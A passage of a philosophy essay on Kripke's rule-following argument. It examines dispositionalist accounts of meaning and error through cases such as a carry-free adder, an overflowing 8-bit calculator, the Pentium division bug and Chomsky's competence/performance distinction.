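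Beliefs cause a further problem. In one of Boghossian's examples, Neil sees a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think so because he believes that magpies look like that, that magpies are the only birds in the area, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead to almost any judgement. The dispositionalist is looking for conditions in which Neil would call only magpies "magpies", and these must exclude every belief that could mislead him.

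Boghossian argues that no reductive description can exclude every misleading belief. There are endlessly many such beliefs, and each is misleading because of its content. To exclude them all without mentioning content, we would need a way to tell in physical terms which belief a given state is. That would already be a reductive theory of content, so the dispositional theory would be redundant. The problem arises in arithmetic as well as in birdwatching. An excellent adder might drop her carries because she believes that the examiner wants only the last digit of each column.

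This is a strong argument against any theory that requires conditions in which error is impossible, but a weaker one if the theory only requires conditions in which error is rare.

### Warren's small steps and normal situations

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) defends a theory of this more modest type. Like the column-by-column reply to the finitude objection, it builds large abilities out of small ones. Warren calls a set of linked dispositions, such as Ruth's for the columns of a long sum, a composite disposition. Someone has a composite disposition to give an answer if the linked dispositions, operating in turn, would produce it. In Guardo's illustration, a very slow adder would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a long sum, yet he is now disposed to do each of its steps.

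To deal with mistakes, Warren puts three conditions on the dispositions that determine meaning:

- Situations are *normal* if nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- A disposition is *general* over a class of situations if she gives the response in the overwhelming majority of them.
- An answer is *stable* if other answers become a vanishing share of the total as she keeps repeating the sum.

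Ruth means addition by "+" if, in normal situations, she has a general disposition to give the sum as her stable answer. None of the three conditions mentions addition or correctness. The theory also correctly counts ordinary slips as mistakes. In Warren's example, Ludwig forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a sum. He would carry it in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, so this time he has made a mistake.

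Unlike Ludwig, Owen forgets to carry in every normal situation, and 28 is as stable an answer for him as 38 is for Ruth. Warren's small steps make the difficulty worse, because each of Owen's dispositions for a single column leaves out the carry, so together they fix carry-free addition for numbers of any length. If these dispositions are the only ones that count, Owen means what Petra means. Warren could accept this and say that Owen has learned a different function. That would be reasonable for some people, but the theory would then not allow for a person who means addition and is consistently bad at it.

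Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, describes a similar case with trees. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell elms from beeches. Suppose a speaker calls both kinds "elms", in good light and with a clear head. She knows that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. Yet by Warren's conditions her word means *elm or beech*. Berg accepts that she might defer to a botanist, but observes that the standard then lies outside the speaker, and someone has to explain what makes the botanist's use correct.

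Some of Berg's other objections are less convincing. One concerns a speaker who calls cows "horses" on a foggy night. Fog is not a normal situation, so Berg asks what determines her meaning there, and suspects that any answer will amount to an appeal to ideal conditions. But Warren can say that her dispositions in normal situations give the word its one meaning, and that she keeps those dispositions in the fog, just as a glass stays fragile when nobody is striking it.

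Berg also asks whether the word "interfering" makes the account circular. People would answer differently without oxygen, but we do not say that oxygen interferes with their thinking. If the reason were that oxygen helps them add, we would be using the rule to define normal situations. Warren replies that normal situations are those in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This avoids the circularity if we can learn from a creature's history how its mechanisms are supposed to work. A later section uses the example of the hoverfly to test that idea.

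Berg's most revealing case is a function called temporal quaddition. It requires Ruth to answer 5 on every prime-numbered attempt at 68 + 57 (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th and so on) and 125 on all the others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, with 25 among the first 100 numbers and 168 among the first 1,000. If Ruth always answers 125, the share of her answers that conflict with temporal quaddition therefore shrinks towards zero. A test that ignores a vanishing share of exceptions can't rule out that she means temporal quaddition and is making increasingly rare mistakes.

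Warren can't rule out temporal quaddition just because it fits only most of Ruth's responses while addition fits all of them. That reply relies on the principle that people mean whatever fits their responses best, which would imply that Owen means carry-free addition. It would also make every regular mistake a correct answer. Warren has to allow some mismatch so that people can make mistakes, and he then needs a reason to prefer one imperfect fit to another.

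Warren admits that a few errors may remain even in normal situations. Berg considers this fatal because, if dispositions in normal situations define what is correct, there is nothing for those errors to violate. But an isolated slip conflicts with what the person would say in the great majority of normal situations, and for Warren the majority sets the standard. Warren's account runs into difficulty when most of the person's answers are mistaken.

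### Why should these dispositions count?

Alexander Miller's criticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, would apply to Warren even if nobody were like Owen. Suppose that Ruth has exactly the dispositions that Warren describes. She might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean some other function and be answering incorrectly. The definition of normal situations would have to rule out the second possibility for each of infinitely many other functions. Miller sees no way to do this without including the condition that Ruth means addition.

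Warren can reply that Miller has misunderstood the theory. If having these dispositions *is* meaning addition, then nobody can have them and mean something else, just as no glass of H<sub>2</sub>O can fail to be water. The definition of normal situations doesn't have to exclude the other functions, because the identity already does. This answers the charge of circularity, but we then need a reason to believe the identity.

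Ruth is disposed to answer 125 when her head is clear, and she may also be disposed to answer 5 on LSD. She has both dispositions now, even if neither condition ever arises. In his privilege argument, Guardo asks why the first disposition determines what is correct and the second does not. He argues that the usual replies to the error objection never address this question. At best, Warren has proved that if the correct answers are those that people give stably in normal situations, then we are not hopelessly wrong about what our words mean. He has not shown that those are the correct answers.

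A dispositionalist might say that certain dispositions determine what "+" means because they produce the right answers. This is circular, because 125 is the right answer only if "+" means addition, and on her account "+" means addition only if those dispositions determine its meaning. She might instead say that they are the dispositions in ideal conditions. She must then choose among several definitions of "ideal", and Guardo thinks she would end up preferring one because it yields addition.

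Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, but Guardo argues that his demand is fair because other reductions meet it. Neuroscientists who locate our general knowledge in the neocortex can point to brain scans and patients with brain lesions, and can sketch how knowledge stored there affects what people do. Identifying water with H<sub>2</sub>O explains why water freezes at 0 °C and why ice is less dense than liquid water. Identifying meaning with certain dispositions should likewise explain why some answers are correct. This demand does not depend on the disputed claim that meaning creates obligations.

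If stable, clear-headed answers count because other people can rely on them, then Owen's 28 counts too, since people who know him can rely on it. Reliability is a sensible reason to take more interest in sober arithmetic than in drunken arithmetic, and it does not assume that anyone is adding. But it only picks out the dispositions that are useful for predicting someone, and these can include regular mistakes.

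### The rest of what Owen would do

Owen uses numbers for more than written addition. If we tip out 19 marbles and then another 19, he counts 38. He knows that 20 comes after 19, though on paper his method gives 10 for 19 + 1. His written answers to 19 + 19 and 19 + 20 are 28 and 39, so one extra marble apparently adds 11. If we show him this, he is puzzled, looks for the fault, and crosses out the 28. Petra, who knows that her puzzle has nothing to do with marbles, does none of these things.

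Jackman's holistic version of dispositionalism can use all of this, because it looks for the interpretation that makes best sense of a person's dispositions as a whole. If Owen means addition, he has one bad habit. If he means carry-free addition, his column sums are perfect, but his counting, his puzzlement and his crossings-out become hard to understand. He and Petra therefore do differ in their dispositions, and the difference favours the verdict most of us would give. This seems to me the best answer a dispositionalist has to the error objection. It also suggests that our confidence in the verdict comes from what Owen does outside his column sums. If his counting matched those sums, and nothing could puzzle him about them, it would be much less clear that he meant addition.

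Paul Horwich reaches a similar result in a different way. In *Meaning* (1998), he identifies a word's meaning with the basic regularity that explains its overall use. Mistakes happen when other causes combine with that regularity. If Owen's use of "+" rests on his readiness to accept that one more marble makes the total one greater, and the column method is a faulty tool he acquired later, then 28 is a mistake. In Petra's case, the column rule is the basic regularity. Which regularity is basic is a question about causes, so Horwich can ask it without assuming that either of them is adding. But for someone who has only met "+" in written columns, the faulty habit might be the basic regularity.

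A reductive theorist still has to describe these wider dispositions without using the rule, and "He accepts corrections" uses it. If an overbearing teacher tells Ruth that 19 + 19 is 28, and she gives in and writes 28, then she and Owen have both changed an answer under pressure. We call only Owen's change a correction because we know which answer is right. Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado appeal to what a speaker would say if she had all the relevant information. Berg objects that what counts as relevant seems to depend on what her words mean. The distances between elms and the sun are not relevant to her use of "elm", but we can say so only because we know that the word refers to a kind of tree.

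Jackman's appeal to what "makes best sense" has a similar weakness. An interpretation usually makes sense of someone by showing that most of what she does is reasonable, given what she believes and wants. A reductive account can't use reasons, beliefs or wants, so a reductive version of holism would need to score interpretations by some purely physical measure of fit and simplicity. Its defender would then have to answer Guardo's question about that measure.

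Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, distinguishes the mental state of meaning something by a sign from the relation between a sign and what it stands for. In school arithmetic, "+" stands for addition whatever Owen means by it, and his teacher may mark 28 wrong for that reason alone. A dispositionalist who wants to explain only the public sign can therefore appeal to the dispositions of everyone who uses it, most of whom carry. This helps with Owen's mistake, but not with mistakes that almost everyone makes, such as taking a cow for a horse in the dark. It also leaves open whether Owen is wrong by a standard of his own, which he must have if he is following a rule.

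### A disposition that something blocks

So far the argument has assumed that if Owen would write 28, he is disposed to write 28. Martin and Heil rejected this assumption in *Rules and Powers* (1998) because it relies on the simple conditional analysis, to which the packed glass is a counterexample.

Handfield and Bird examine this defence in detail in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. They distinguish two kinds of interference. A *fink* removes the disposition before it can operate. For example, if a fire in a grate grows too hot, a sprinkler puts it out, so it loses its power to burn the house down. A *mask*, which they also call an antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. In this case, steel plates drop around the grate, containing the fire while it burns as fiercely as before.

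Suppose Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets one of the carries, and writes 456 instead of 466. (Owen would drop both carries and write 356.) By the simple conditional analysis, Saul was disposed to answer 456, so he meant some function for which 456 is correct. Martin and Heil can say that he was disposed to answer 466 all along, but something interfered. Handfield and Bird agree that this is the natural thing to say if a sudden noise distracted him.

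But people also forget to carry when conditions are good. If Saul does, the cause is in Saul himself. Handfield and Bird argue that an object cannot have a disposition if its own nature prevents the disposition from operating. If a sorcerer changes a glass internally so that a blow would immediately toughen its structure, the glass is not fragile. They also compare two milk-drinkers. Joon's body doesn't make the enzyme that digests lactose, so he adds some to his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes the enzyme. Nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant too and that his own digestion masks it.

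Michael Fara has suggested an exception for temporary states. A man who gets ill from lemons may feel fine if he drinks some milk first, but he still seems to be disposed to get ill while the milk protects him. If this is right, Saul can keep his disposition to add while he is drunk. But Fara accepts that a permanent change to the man's stomach would remove the disposition. Owen's habit is internal and lasting, so the defence does not cover him even with Fara's exception.

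Handfield and Bird then consider what happens if they are wrong, and a permanent internal mask can coexist with the disposition it blocks. Saul would be disposed to answer 466 and also, because of his poor memory, to answer 456. If having a disposition to conform to a rule is enough for following it, he is following two conflicting rules at once. We need a principled reason to say that one disposition is his grasp of the rule and the other is interference. They call this the privileging problem. It resembles Guardo's argument, though Guardo's applies even when no disposition is blocked.

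The most natural solution is to look inside Saul for one part that adds and another that interferes with it. Handfield and Bird think the same problem then arises for the parts. The adding part handles one pair of digits at a time, so for longer numbers it needs a memory to hold the carried 1. If we count a reliable memory as part of the adding mechanism but an unreliable one as interference, we are choosing the boundary to get addition. They do not conclude that the problem is insoluble, because neuropsychologists already divide the brain into working parts on other grounds, and the evolutionary history of those parts might supply another way to divide it.

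Evidence of that kind could bear on Owen. If he learned to carry as a child, and researchers found the old mechanism intact but suppressed by a later habit, we would have an independent reason to call the habit a mask. If he never learned to carry, there is no such mechanism to find. His answer of 28 may still be a mistake, because he wants to know how many marbles there are, but a mask can't explain why it counts as a mistake.

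### Which circles are fatal

Whether circularity matters depends on what the account is for. Saying that Owen gives the sum except when he makes a mistake is useless to everyone, since we could equally say that he gives the total you get without carrying except when he makes a mistake. Someone who already believes that he means addition can accept the first statement, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer it to the second.

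An account that explains one kind of content by means of another is different. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that a dispositional theory doesn't have to appeal to dispositions to *conform*. As a first attempt, it might hold that someone follows the rule "if *C*, do *A*" if and only if she would do *A* whenever it seemed to her that *C*. A woman who takes a pill every six hours by a fast watch is then following her rule, although she takes the pills too early. Yamada calls this formula inadequate as it stands, and it doesn't help with Owen, who sees his figures correctly. But it shows how a theory can allow for error without a list of good conditions.

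The formula relies on how things seem to a person, which is a matter of content, so it cannot explain all content in physical terms. This reliance is not a problem if the aim is only to explain how people follow rules, given that they can already perceive and think. A theorist with this more limited aim can also exclude misleading beliefs by saying what they are about, and can say that 28 is wrong because Owen is trying to find out how many marbles there are. Boghossian took this kind of position in 1989. He thought a substantial account could be given of how words get their meaning from thoughts, but that the content of thoughts does not reduce to anything else.

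The drawback is that, on this view, no simpler fact explains what makes Owen's intention an intention to find the total and not the carry-free total. Guardo concedes that the repeated circularity is some evidence for a view like Boghossian's, because we would expect a basic feature of the world to keep turning up in attempts to explain it away. But he doesn't accept the view. He thinks the reductions fail because nothing in the world corresponds to the idea of meaning they are trying to reduce, and we would expect repeated failures if that were true too.

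## A pocket calculator that gives a wrong answer

Owen's behavior with the marbles gave us a reason to call his 28 a mistake, but an adding circuit doesn't count marbles or get puzzled. Suppose a calculator's adder works with eight binary digits, or bits, so it can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Someone keys in 200 + 100, and the display shows 44.

In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. The circuit adds them column by column from the right, with carrying, and the full result is 100101100, or 300. That result has nine digits, but the calculator keeps only eight, so it drops the leading 1, which is worth 256, and 44 remains.

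If a calculator gives 44 for 200 + 100, we could say that it adds and gets this sum wrong, or that it adds modulo 256, subtracting 256 whenever the total is 256 or more, and gets the sum right. Some engineers would want a calculator that adds modulo 256, for example to work out where a pointer stops on a dial with 256 marks numbered from 0. A pointer that starts at 200 and moves on by 100 marks stops at 44.

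### What we can learn from the wiring

The adder is easier to study than Ruth. It accepts only 65,536 pairs of numbers, so we can try them all, or trace the wiring and work out every answer in advance. A former programmer made a similar argument in reply to Feser's *kripke contra computationalism* (2012), a blog post on Kripke's argument about machines. He granted that inputs and outputs are ambiguous but thought that logic gates are not. He wrote that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could work out whether it was adding or quadding.

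He is right that the wiring rules out many strange functions, including any on which this adder would answer 5. But the wiring is the same whether we say that the calculator adds badly or that it adds modulo 256. The function each gate computes is also less definite than he supposed. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does.

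The adder's bits have more than one standard reading too. In two's complement, the usual code for negative numbers, an eight-bit pattern that begins with 1 stands for 256 less than it otherwise would, so 11001000 stands for −56. Course notes from Georgia Tech use a three-bit example to show that whether a result is an overflow error depends on the code. The same is true of our adder:

| How we read the bits | 11001000 + 01100100 gives 00101100 | 01100100 + 01100100 gives 11001000 |
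|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 0 to 255 | 200 + 100 = 44, wrong | 100 + 100 = 200, right |
| Addition modulo 256 | 200 + 100 = 44, right | 100 + 100 = 200, right |
| Addition, numbers from −128 to 127 | −56 + 100 = 44, right | 100 + 100 = −56, wrong |

Many adders have an extra wire for the 1 that drops off the end. According to a University of Delaware tutorial, the result for ordinary positive numbers is correct only if this final carry is 0. A lamp connected to the wire would be just as useful on the dial, where it would show that the pointer had passed 0, so the lamp wouldn't be a sign that the circuit is for ordinary addition.

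### Rocks and walls that compute

Hilary Putnam and John Searle drew a much stronger conclusion from our freedom to interpret physical states. On Putnam's early account of computation, a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its states with the states of the computation so that the two sequences match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* applies this to a rock that warms in the morning sun from *T* to *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we pair *T* and *T* + 2 with 0, and the other two temperatures with 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps flipping a bit. Putnam later argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Searle suggested that we could interpret the molecules in his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

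Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's proof fails. A common reply to such proofs is that the pairing must also hold for what *would* happen in other circumstances. If the rock were at temperature *T* in the evening, it would cool, so it has no tendency to go from 0 to 1. Schweizer answers in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that real machines meet this condition only to a degree, since a six-digit calculator can't add a million and a million. That is true, but the difference in degree is enormous, because our adder would go into the right state for any of thousands of inputs, while the rock matches its program for one morning.

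Schweizer's main point does not depend on the claim about walls, however. He argues that if even two computational descriptions fit a device equally well, nothing in the device makes one of them the real one. The table above contains three such descriptions. All three fit everything the adder would do, so its dispositions do not distinguish between them.

### The Pentium division fault

In practice, people are often certain that a machine has made a mistake. In October 1994, a number theorist called Nicely noticed that the Pentium, Intel's new processor, gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441. He got the same result on three Pentium computers, while his older machines gave the right one. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, reported a larger error. He divided 4195835 by 3145727 and multiplied the result by 3145727, which should have given 4195835. He got 4195579, which is 256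 too low. The quotient should be about 1.33382, and his computer had used about 1.33374. Andrew Schulman, introducing Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, tried the same division on a pocket calculator that had come free with a $19.95 spell checker and got 1.3338204.

The Pentium used a version of long division in base 4 that allowed negative digits. At each step it looked up the next digit of the quotient in a table with 2,048 entries. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman 1997) explains that five entries were 0 when they should have been 2. If *p* is the current remainder, *d* the divisor and *q* the digit from the table, the next remainder is 4(*p* − *qd*), which must never exceed 8/3 of *d* in size. At a faulty entry, *p* is just below that limit. Subtracting 2*d* would keep the next remainder within the limit, but the 0 means nothing is subtracted, so the next remainder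 is about ten times *d* and no choice of later digits can make up the difference.

Intel blamed a script that had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, eleven of which don't affect any division. The pattern of missing entries fits a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end.

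The faulty Pentium gets only about one in nine billion random divisions wrong. Intel at first considered the fault trivial, but eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. People argued publicly about how much the error mattered, but nobody defended the Pentium by saying that it was correctly computing some function other than division.

Yet there is a function that every faulty Pentium computed perfectly. It equals the true quotient except for the affected pairs of numbers, where it equals whatever the faulty chip gives. The fault was in the design, which the chips followed, and they gave the same answer each time. People had three reasons for calling 1.33374 an error, all of which depended on what the chip was for. Intel had sold it as a chip that divides, it was supposed to meet a technical standard (IEEE 754) that requires results to be accurate to the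 last bit, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying.

A follower of David Lewis might say that the facts about the chip itself favour division, because division is the more natural function and the faulty chip comes very close to computing it. Intel's repair seems to support this. Filling all the unused entries in the table with 2 smoothed out a jagged boundary and reduced the rows of circuitry the table needed from 112 to 74, so the correct chip was the simpler one. But the same reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion about our calculator. Addition modulo 256 is a simple, well-behaved function that fits the adder exactly, so 44 would count as the right answer even in a calculator sold for household accounts.

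### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke made the general point in a long footnote to his 1982 book and developed it in a 1984 lecture in Austria. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of the lecture. The argument targets functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program. A mechanical adder carries 1 by turning a gear and an electronic one by sending a pulse, but both are carrying 1. Functionalists hold that multiplying in one's head is likewise running a certain routine in the brain, whatever the brain is made of. Kripke asks what makes that routine a routine for multiplying.

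No finite automaton can multiply numbers of every size, and a brain is fairly compared with a finite automaton because its storage is limited. This is a problem for the suggestion that the routine gives the product of any two numbers. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length, because if it reads them digit by digit from the right, it only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1, which takes two internal states. Multiplication can require more memory as the numbers get longer. For example, the binary number consisting of a 1 followed by *n* zeros, multiplied by itself, gives a 1 followed by 2*n* zeros. When the machine has read the last digits of its input, it still has *n* digits to write, all of them 0 except the final 1. It must therefore count up to *n*, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot do that for every *n*.

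A functionalist can compare the brain with a Turing machine instead, since a Turing machine has unlimited storage. Kripke replies that what we call a Turing machine is really a program, an abstract thing that physical objects carry out imperfectly. Every real machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. Its actual outputs therefore fit other functions as well as they fit multiplication. Burgess calls one of them "nultiplication":

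- *x* nultiplied by *y* = *x* × *y*, if both numbers are less than *N*
- *x* nultiplied by *y* = 0, in every other case

Here *N* is a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nultiplication agrees with multiplication on every problem anyone will ever meet, like the versions of quus that diverge from addition only at enormous numbers.

The natural reply is that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction. Burgess considers Kripke's answer to this the most important part of the argument. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and nothing in physics specifies what an object is supposed to do. "This machine is malfunctioning" is therefore incomplete until we add "considered as a realisation of program *T*". Once a particular program is given, the completed statement may well describe a physical fact.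 But the same output can be a malfunction relative to a multiplication program and correct relative to a nultiplication program, and the physical facts do not determine which program the machine realises.

Buechner (2011) describes the result as a circle in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. We have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to identify its breakdowns. Even a melted component may be working as intended. One of Feser's readers points out that engineers design fuses to melt. We know that a fuse that melts under too much current is working because we know what fuses are for.

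The argument shows that "correct" and "malfunction" require a standard, and that the machine's dispositions, which fit several standards, do not supply one. This is consistent with machines having definite physical dispositions, since anyone with a circuit diagram can predict that our calculator will display 44. The argument also does not depend on machines being unreliable, since the faulty Pentiums behaved very predictably.

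### The people who made it

We normally have a standard for a calculator's answers because we can ask its designers what they meant it to do. The answer 44 is wrong if they meant it for household accounts, but right if they meant it to track the dial. Kripke thinks that because people built the computers we know to run particular programs, we overlook how much "malfunction" depends on a program.

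But it matters which of the designers' intentions we judge the machine by. Intel's engineers intended the Pentium to divide, but they also intended it to contain the table they had worked out, and the chip matched that table perfectly. We call the table a mistake because they chose it as a means of dividing, so their aim takes priority over their choice of means. A purchaser can have aims too, and may buy our adder to track a dial although its designers meant it for accounts. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, asks which users get to decide what a computer computes and how competent they must be, but does not try to answer.

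Even when everyone agrees about the aim, appealing to it only moves Kripke's question from the chip to the engineers. Something must make it true that they intended division, and if that is another disposition, we face the same problem as with Ruth. If we accept, as Boghossian did in 1989, that intentions have a content that nothing simpler explains, then the engineers' intentions can explain why 44 is a mistake, but the account is no longer reductive.

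The brain is a harder case because it has no human designer, since anyone who designed the first brain would already have needed one. Burgess adds that a divine designer would help us only by telling us which program the brain was meant to run. Feser objects that the meaning of our thoughts would then belong to God and not to us, just as the meaning of a sentence belongs to the people who use it and not to the ink. Natural selection is the obvious substitute for a designer. Feser, following Buechner, replies that for any program selection might have favoured, another has the same survival value. Boghossian made a similar reply in Ruth's case. But a creature that treated 200 + 100 as 44 might well starve, so Feser's reply is much less plausible for our adder.

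### Stabler's way out of the circle

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that Kripke's circle is avoidable. In his view, the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration". An earlier work, Stabler's *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology* (1981), contains an account of the standard type. It pairs physical states of a machine with numbers. If *f*(*s*) is the number paired with state *s*, the machine counts as an adding machine if physical laws guarantee that:

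- whenever two of its parts are in states *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, then in certain physical circumstances *C* the machine goes into a state *s*<sub>3</sub> such that *f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) = *f*(*s*<sub>3</sub>)

This condition doesn't mention malfunction. *C* might be a range of temperatures and a steady supply of current, and an engineer could measure both without knowing what the circuit was for.

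*A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026) discusses the example Stabler used against Kripke, a simple conductor that receives a number of voltage pulses at one end and passes on the same number at the other. If nothing intervenes and the conductor works as it should, the laws of physics guarantee that *n* pulses in will produce *n* pulses out, for any *n*. Stabler concludes that the device computes the identity function, which returns the number it is given.

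Ramos-Díaz replies by supposing that the conductor can't pass on more than ten pulses, and that any longer series produces nothing. It then behaves like a device for "quidentity", a function that returns small numbers unchanged but returns 0 for large ones. We might say that the conductor computes identity and fails above ten. People on another planet, where quidentity is the familiar function, might say that it computes quidentity without failing. The physics of the conductor explains why eleven pulses produce nothing, but not whether the conductor should have passed them on.

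Stabler has a better answer to this than Ramos-Díaz allows. If the conductor stops at ten because it overheats, we can cool it and see whether eleven pulses get through. If they do, the limit came from the surroundings, just as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking, and the conductor itself was disposed to pass on any number. The people on the other planet could still say that the device is meant to cut out when it gets hot, as a fuse is. But that is a claim about its purpose, and Stabler can reply that he was only describing what it does in circumstances *C*. His account is circular only if his sole reason for choosing cool conditions is that they yield the identity function.

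The conductor is an unusually favourable example, however. It needs no memory, so we can imagine it handling a million pulses just by supposing that it stays cool and lasts long enough. The two-state machine that adds digit by digit is nearly as favourable, provided that someone keeps feeding it digits. But our calculator could not answer 300 however cool it stayed. It would need a ninth column, which would make it a different circuit, just as Boghossian's Golf with a Ferrari engine is a different car. A machine that multiplies would need more and more storage as the numbers grew. A brain that multiplies large numbers without pen and paper seems closer to these machines than to the conductor.

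The Pentium is a harder case for Stabler, because physical laws guaranteed that it would give about 1.33374 in normal conditions. If we apply his type of condition strictly, the chip computed, without error, the strange function that fits all its answers, rather than division. Likewise, our calculator meets the condition for addition modulo 256 but not for addition. We could count it as an adding machine by excluding every pair of numbers with a sum above 255. But the physical circumstances are the same for those pairs as for any others, and the only reason to exclude them is that the calculator gets them wrong.

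Stabler can therefore explain without circularity which functions a machine computes over the inputs it can handle, but not how a machine could be working normally and still give a wrong answer. Engineers could accept that limit, since they can judge an answer wrong by what they intended the machine to do. A dispositionalist about people also has to explain mistakes made by someone who is functioning normally, because Owen is in good health and still gets 19 + 19 wrong.

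In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) gives up the search for a reductive account. He holds that a system implements a program if the program accurately describes it, and one of his conditions explicitly requires the system to start in the right state unless there is "internal malfunction". He also holds that a model with unlimited memory, however useful, is strictly false of a desktop computer, so the computer does not implement it. On this view no calculator implements addition for numbers of every size. This is not a problem for calculators, which only have to be right about the sums people give them. Applied to Ruth, the view would mean that nothing in her brain implements the function she means by "plus".

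## A speaker who knows a grammar without being able to state it

Leila grew up speaking English. She can tell at once that "I gave the book to John" is English and "I the book to John gave" is not, although nobody taught her a rule about it. If we ask her for the rule, she will probably answer that the scrambled sentence just sounds wrong. We could ask the calculator's designers what they had in mind, but nobody designed Leila's brain, so we need another way to find out which rules, if any, are in it.

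Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics in the 1950s, holds that a speaker can know a grammatical rule without being able to state it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes what is now the received view, that knowing a language means having an internal representation of its grammatical rules, which speakers use when they talk and listen. The rules are finite in number, but some apply to their own results ("Omar thinks that Ruth thinks that it is raining"), so they generate infinitely many sentences.

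Leila's knowledge of her grammar is tacit, meaning that a theorist attributes it to her to explain her behaviour although she cannot state it. She cannot bring the rules to consciousness, and she may lack the concepts a linguist would use to write them down. The Encyclopedia compares this case with a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe the cyclist's movements, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. Anyone who thinks that Leila knows her grammar must explain how she differs from the cyclist.

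### Competence and performance

Chomsky separates competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, which is what she does with it. Performance also depends on memory, attention and background noise. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Most people struggle to understand it. For Chomsky, the sentence is within an English speaker's competence, but her memory is too limited for her to process it easily. If she says "The letters on the table is for you" and then corrects herself, she has made an error of performance.

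The distinction might answer two of the objections to dispositionalism. Leila's competence can cover sentences too long for her to follow, and it can remain intact while she makes mistakes. But this helps only if we can identify her competence without first deciding which sentences are correct for her.

Chomsky denies that competence is a disposition to speak in certain ways. In 1980 he imagined an English speaker with a brain injury that leaves the language centres of her brain undamaged but stops her using English in speech, comprehension and even thought. When the effects wear off, she can use English as before without relearning it. Chomsky thinks she knew English the whole time. Since she could not use it for part of that time, he concludes that knowing a language is not an ability.

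Anthony Kenny replied that Leila kept the ability too and was only unable to exercise it. Chomsky objected that Kenny had invented a new sense of "ability" designed to have all the properties of knowledge. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, sides with Kenny. An orchestral conductor cannot conduct while she is asleep, but nobody thinks she loses the skill every night and recovers it every morning without practice. The distinction between having an ability and being able to exercise it is therefore an ordinary one, and the packed glass illustrates it too. Handfield and Bird doubt that masks can be internal, as Leila's injury is. But her injury is temporary and leaves the language centres unchanged, so it resembles the cases for which Fara makes an exception.

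Kenny's reply works, but it brings him close to Chomsky's position. We can say that Leila kept her English because she needed no lessons to get it back, and the obvious explanation for that is that the structure underlying it survived. Kenny and Chomsky can both accept that she has a stored state, but they disagree about whether to call what it gives her an ability.

Tsohatzidis then tries to turn the example against Chomsky. A child suffers a similar injury a few weeks after birth and dies at the age of ten without ever having used or understood a word, though her brain otherwise grows naturally. She obviously knows no English, and Tsohatzidis infers that we cannot attribute knowledge of a language without any reference to behaviour. Chomsky can easily reply that a child reaches the state of knowing English through exposure to it, and this child could make nothing of what she heard, so there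 is no reason to think she ever reached that state. A better test would be a child who had never used English but whose brain had somehow got into the same state as Leila's. It is much less obvious whether that child would know English.

### Two grammars that fit the same speaker

Even if Leila has a state that contains a grammar, W. V. O. Quine's challenge is to say which grammar it contains. Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, explains this with two groups of Danish children who learn English from different grammar books, which they consult whenever they construct a sentence. The books contain different rules but allow exactly the same sentences. The children's sentences therefore *fit* both grammars, but each group is *guided* only by the one in its own book.

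Two grammars can agree in this way and still divide "Leila read the letter" differently. One divides it into a subject and a predicate, "read the letter", and then divides the predicate into a verb and an object. The other divides the sentence into subject, verb and object in one step. With suitable changes to their other rules, both grammars allow the same sentences, so Leila's judgements about which sentences are English won't favour either. She has never consulted a grammar book, so Quine concludes that nothing makes one of these grammars hers rather than the other.

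According to Cain, Chomsky took Quine to be pointing out that the evidence leaves room for more than one theory, which is true in every science. But Quine claims that there is no fact about which grammar the speaker knows. His problem also differs from Kripke's, because addition and quus give different answers to some sums, while Quine's grammars produce exactly the same sentences. An account of rules could therefore solve one problem without solving the other.

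Chomsky holds that a speaker may use one grammar and not another that generates the same sentences, and that a claim about which one she uses is true or false in much the same way as a claim about the structure of benzene. He therefore needs to explain what using one grammar rather than the other consists in.

### Ten names and ten predicates

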